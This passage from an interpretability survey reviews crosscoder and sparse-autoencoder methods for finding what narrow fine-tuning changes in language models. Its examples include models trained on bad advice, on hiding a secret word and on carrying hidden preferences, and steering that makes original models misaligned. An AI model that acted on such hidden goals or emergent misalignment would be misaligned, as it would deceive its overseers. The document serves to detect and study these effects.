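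Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with known narrow fine-tuning, including models trained on bad advice, on false facts, on hiding a secret word, and on number sequences that carried a preference for cats. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that fitted the training topic and changed the model's behaviour when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A version that only reserved some latents for shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary crosscoders succeeded on four or five, as the paper gives different figures in different passages.

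The researchers also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the ratios fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent's two decoder vectors are equally long. No latent had a systematic effect on behaviour. Few studies of spread include a test this direct, and it takes little effort because it needs no fine-tuned model.

In the models trained on bad advice, the method found one latent that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusal. Steering with the first made the original models misaligned too. In models trained on bad medical advice, steering with this latent often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. This looks like spread from one kind of advice to another, but the method doesn't show how it happened. By design, the method assigns any difference between the models to latents outside the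 shared group, even if fine-tuning only strengthened a feature that both models already had. The steering results on the original models suggest that fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature here.

A dictionary may not be necessary for this kind of search. Kassem and colleagues compared their method with one that works directly on differences between activations, and the two did about equally well on most tasks. The direct method did better on the preference for cats, but it also had the help of an AI agent that could question the model repeatedly.

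### High scores with nearly random directions

Researchers often defend an SAE by citing its evaluation scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE needs good directions to score well.

The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is a harsh test because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, random interference is typically about 0.45, three times what it would be for 50 active features in Gemma 2 2B. The result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding most of the features, but the recovery rates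 may not carry over to language models.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder, one froze the encoder, and a "soft-frozen" version kept each decoder vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The table shows averages over three runs for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where guessing scores .50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

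| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .85 | .72 | .72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | .79 | .66 | .73 |
| Frozen decoder | .57 | .69 | .55 |
| Frozen encoder | .48 | .64 | .64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also nearly as easy to interpret. Given only a latent's description, a language model identified which texts activated it with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE's latents.

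The soft-frozen SAE could learn more than "nearly random" suggests. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start, which is almost 30 times the typical chance overlap in Gemma 2 2B. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter control, and it did clearly worse at causal editing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs significantly beat the frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Shi and colleagues add that causal editing was informative only at this layer, since trained and frozen SAEs both scored around 0.5 at the other two sites. They also cite a test of how precisely a few latents can control one known computation, in which a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones.

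So SAEs do learn something about the model from training. Shi and colleagues also describe clearer evidence of this, in which SAEs trained on a chess-playing model reconstructed the board with a score of .85, compared with .01 for SAEs trained on a random, untrained network. Linear probes scored .98. But Korznikov and colleagues show that a good description or a decent detection score doesn't establish that a latent's direction is right.

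Any study that compares decoder vectors can underestimate the overlap between features if the dictionary recovers their directions poorly. Suppose two latents each have a similarity of 0.6 to the feature it should represent, and the rest of each vector is random. If the two features have a similarity of 0.3, the latents' similarity will be only about 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.11. Absorption has the opposite effect and makes perpendicular features look closer, so a low similarity between two latents can be as misleading as a high one.

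### Four labelled concepts at once

Most evaluations check one concept at a time, so they can't detect spread. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured several known concepts together. They used a small grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They could also make two labels correlate, for instance by making most science sentences positive.

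Ordinary probes and several kinds of SAE were trained on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The probes tracked the concepts better than any single SAE latent until the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training sentences reached about 0.9.

The latents separated the concepts well by the usual standards, since most of them helped to predict only one of the four. But each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers generally needed about ten before adding more stopped helping much, and for one SAE design, even 50 weren't enough. This makes the dilution example quite realistic, since tense and sentiment are simpler concepts than harm.

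Mueller and colleagues then steered with the latent that best tracked each concept, setting it to five times its highest normal activation. They used probes at the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score for each latent is the change in its target concept divided by the total change in the other three. A score of 1 means that the target moved as much as the others combined. The table gives average scores for SAEs trained on sentences with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two concepts. The shift SAE learns from differences between pairs of sentences.

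| SAE design | Pythia-70M, weak | Pythia-70M, strong | Gemma 2 2B, weak | Gemma 2 2B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | .29 | .31 | .25 | .29 |
| Top-K | .84 | .53 | .45 | .67 |
| Shift SAE | .29 | .50 | .37 | .36 |

Steering one concept also moved others. A selectivity of .25 means that the other concepts changed four times as much in total as the target. That total covers seven to nine values, such as "past" and "fantasy", so each changed on average roughly half as much as the target. The total also somewhat exaggerates the spread, because a shift from present to past tense counts twice, once for each tense. A few latents were much more selective, with scores above 1.

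Stronger correlations in the training sentences didn't consistently make selectivity worse, so mixing by the SAE during training can't be the whole explanation. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by how well they tracked the concept, gave larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the result almost perfectly matched the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least .98. They had expected that latents which each represent one concept, and don't interact, would also be selective. This doesn't follow, because the effects of separate pushes add up in the first-order formula for steering whether the overlaps are large or small. Additivity therefore makes side effects easier to predict but doesn't reduce them.

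The experiment provides limited evidence about values because its sentences come from a narrow grammar and its scores come from probes on activations instead of from the text the models wrote. The residual stream carries the steering vector forward, so a probe at the end may detect the vector itself even if the model doesn't use it. Repeating the test with the probes' own directions as steering vectors would show how much of the spread comes from the SAE's latents.

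### Checking a claim of spread

Suppose a researcher believes that fine-tuning on insecure code has strengthened a model's harm feature on medical questions. These checks would catch most of the errors above.

1. Train a probe for harm on the original model, using text on many topics but no code. Run both models on the same medical questions and answers, and measure how far the probe's reading changes. Then compare this change with the sum over all the latents and with the reconstruction error along the probe's direction. Don't rely on the one latent whose label says "harm".

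2. Repeat the measurements with random directions that vary as much as real activations do, and with a dictionary whose decoder stayed frozen at random values. Include a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code, because any training on code may shift the activations.

3. Use at least three dictionary sizes and three random seeds for each, and report the whole range of results. Public SAEs often cover several sizes but rarely several seeds. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each of their SAEs, so nine similar ones would take four or five days.

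4. Before comparing two groups of latents, such as those for insecure code and toxic text, remove any that appear in both and report how many there were. This doesn't correct for absorption. For that, compare probe directions as well, and train each probe on examples where the other concept is equally common on both sides.

5. Intervene on the model and score what it writes. Remove the measured change along the harm direction while the fine-tuned model answers, and add the same change to the original model. Do both again with a random direction of equal size. Judges who don't know which version they are reading should score the medical answers and the code separately.

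The last check should count the most when the others disagree. If the latents change but the probe and the answers don't, the most likely cause is a sensitive encoder. If the answers get worse but the probe and the latents don't change, the change is probably along a different direction or in another layer. If removing the harm direction repairs the medical advice but leaves the code insecure, and removing a random direction has no effect, the spread very likely happened through the harm direction.

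Even then, the harm direction could be one shared feature or the average of several overlapping features. Determining which would require the corrected push proposed earlier for split latents.
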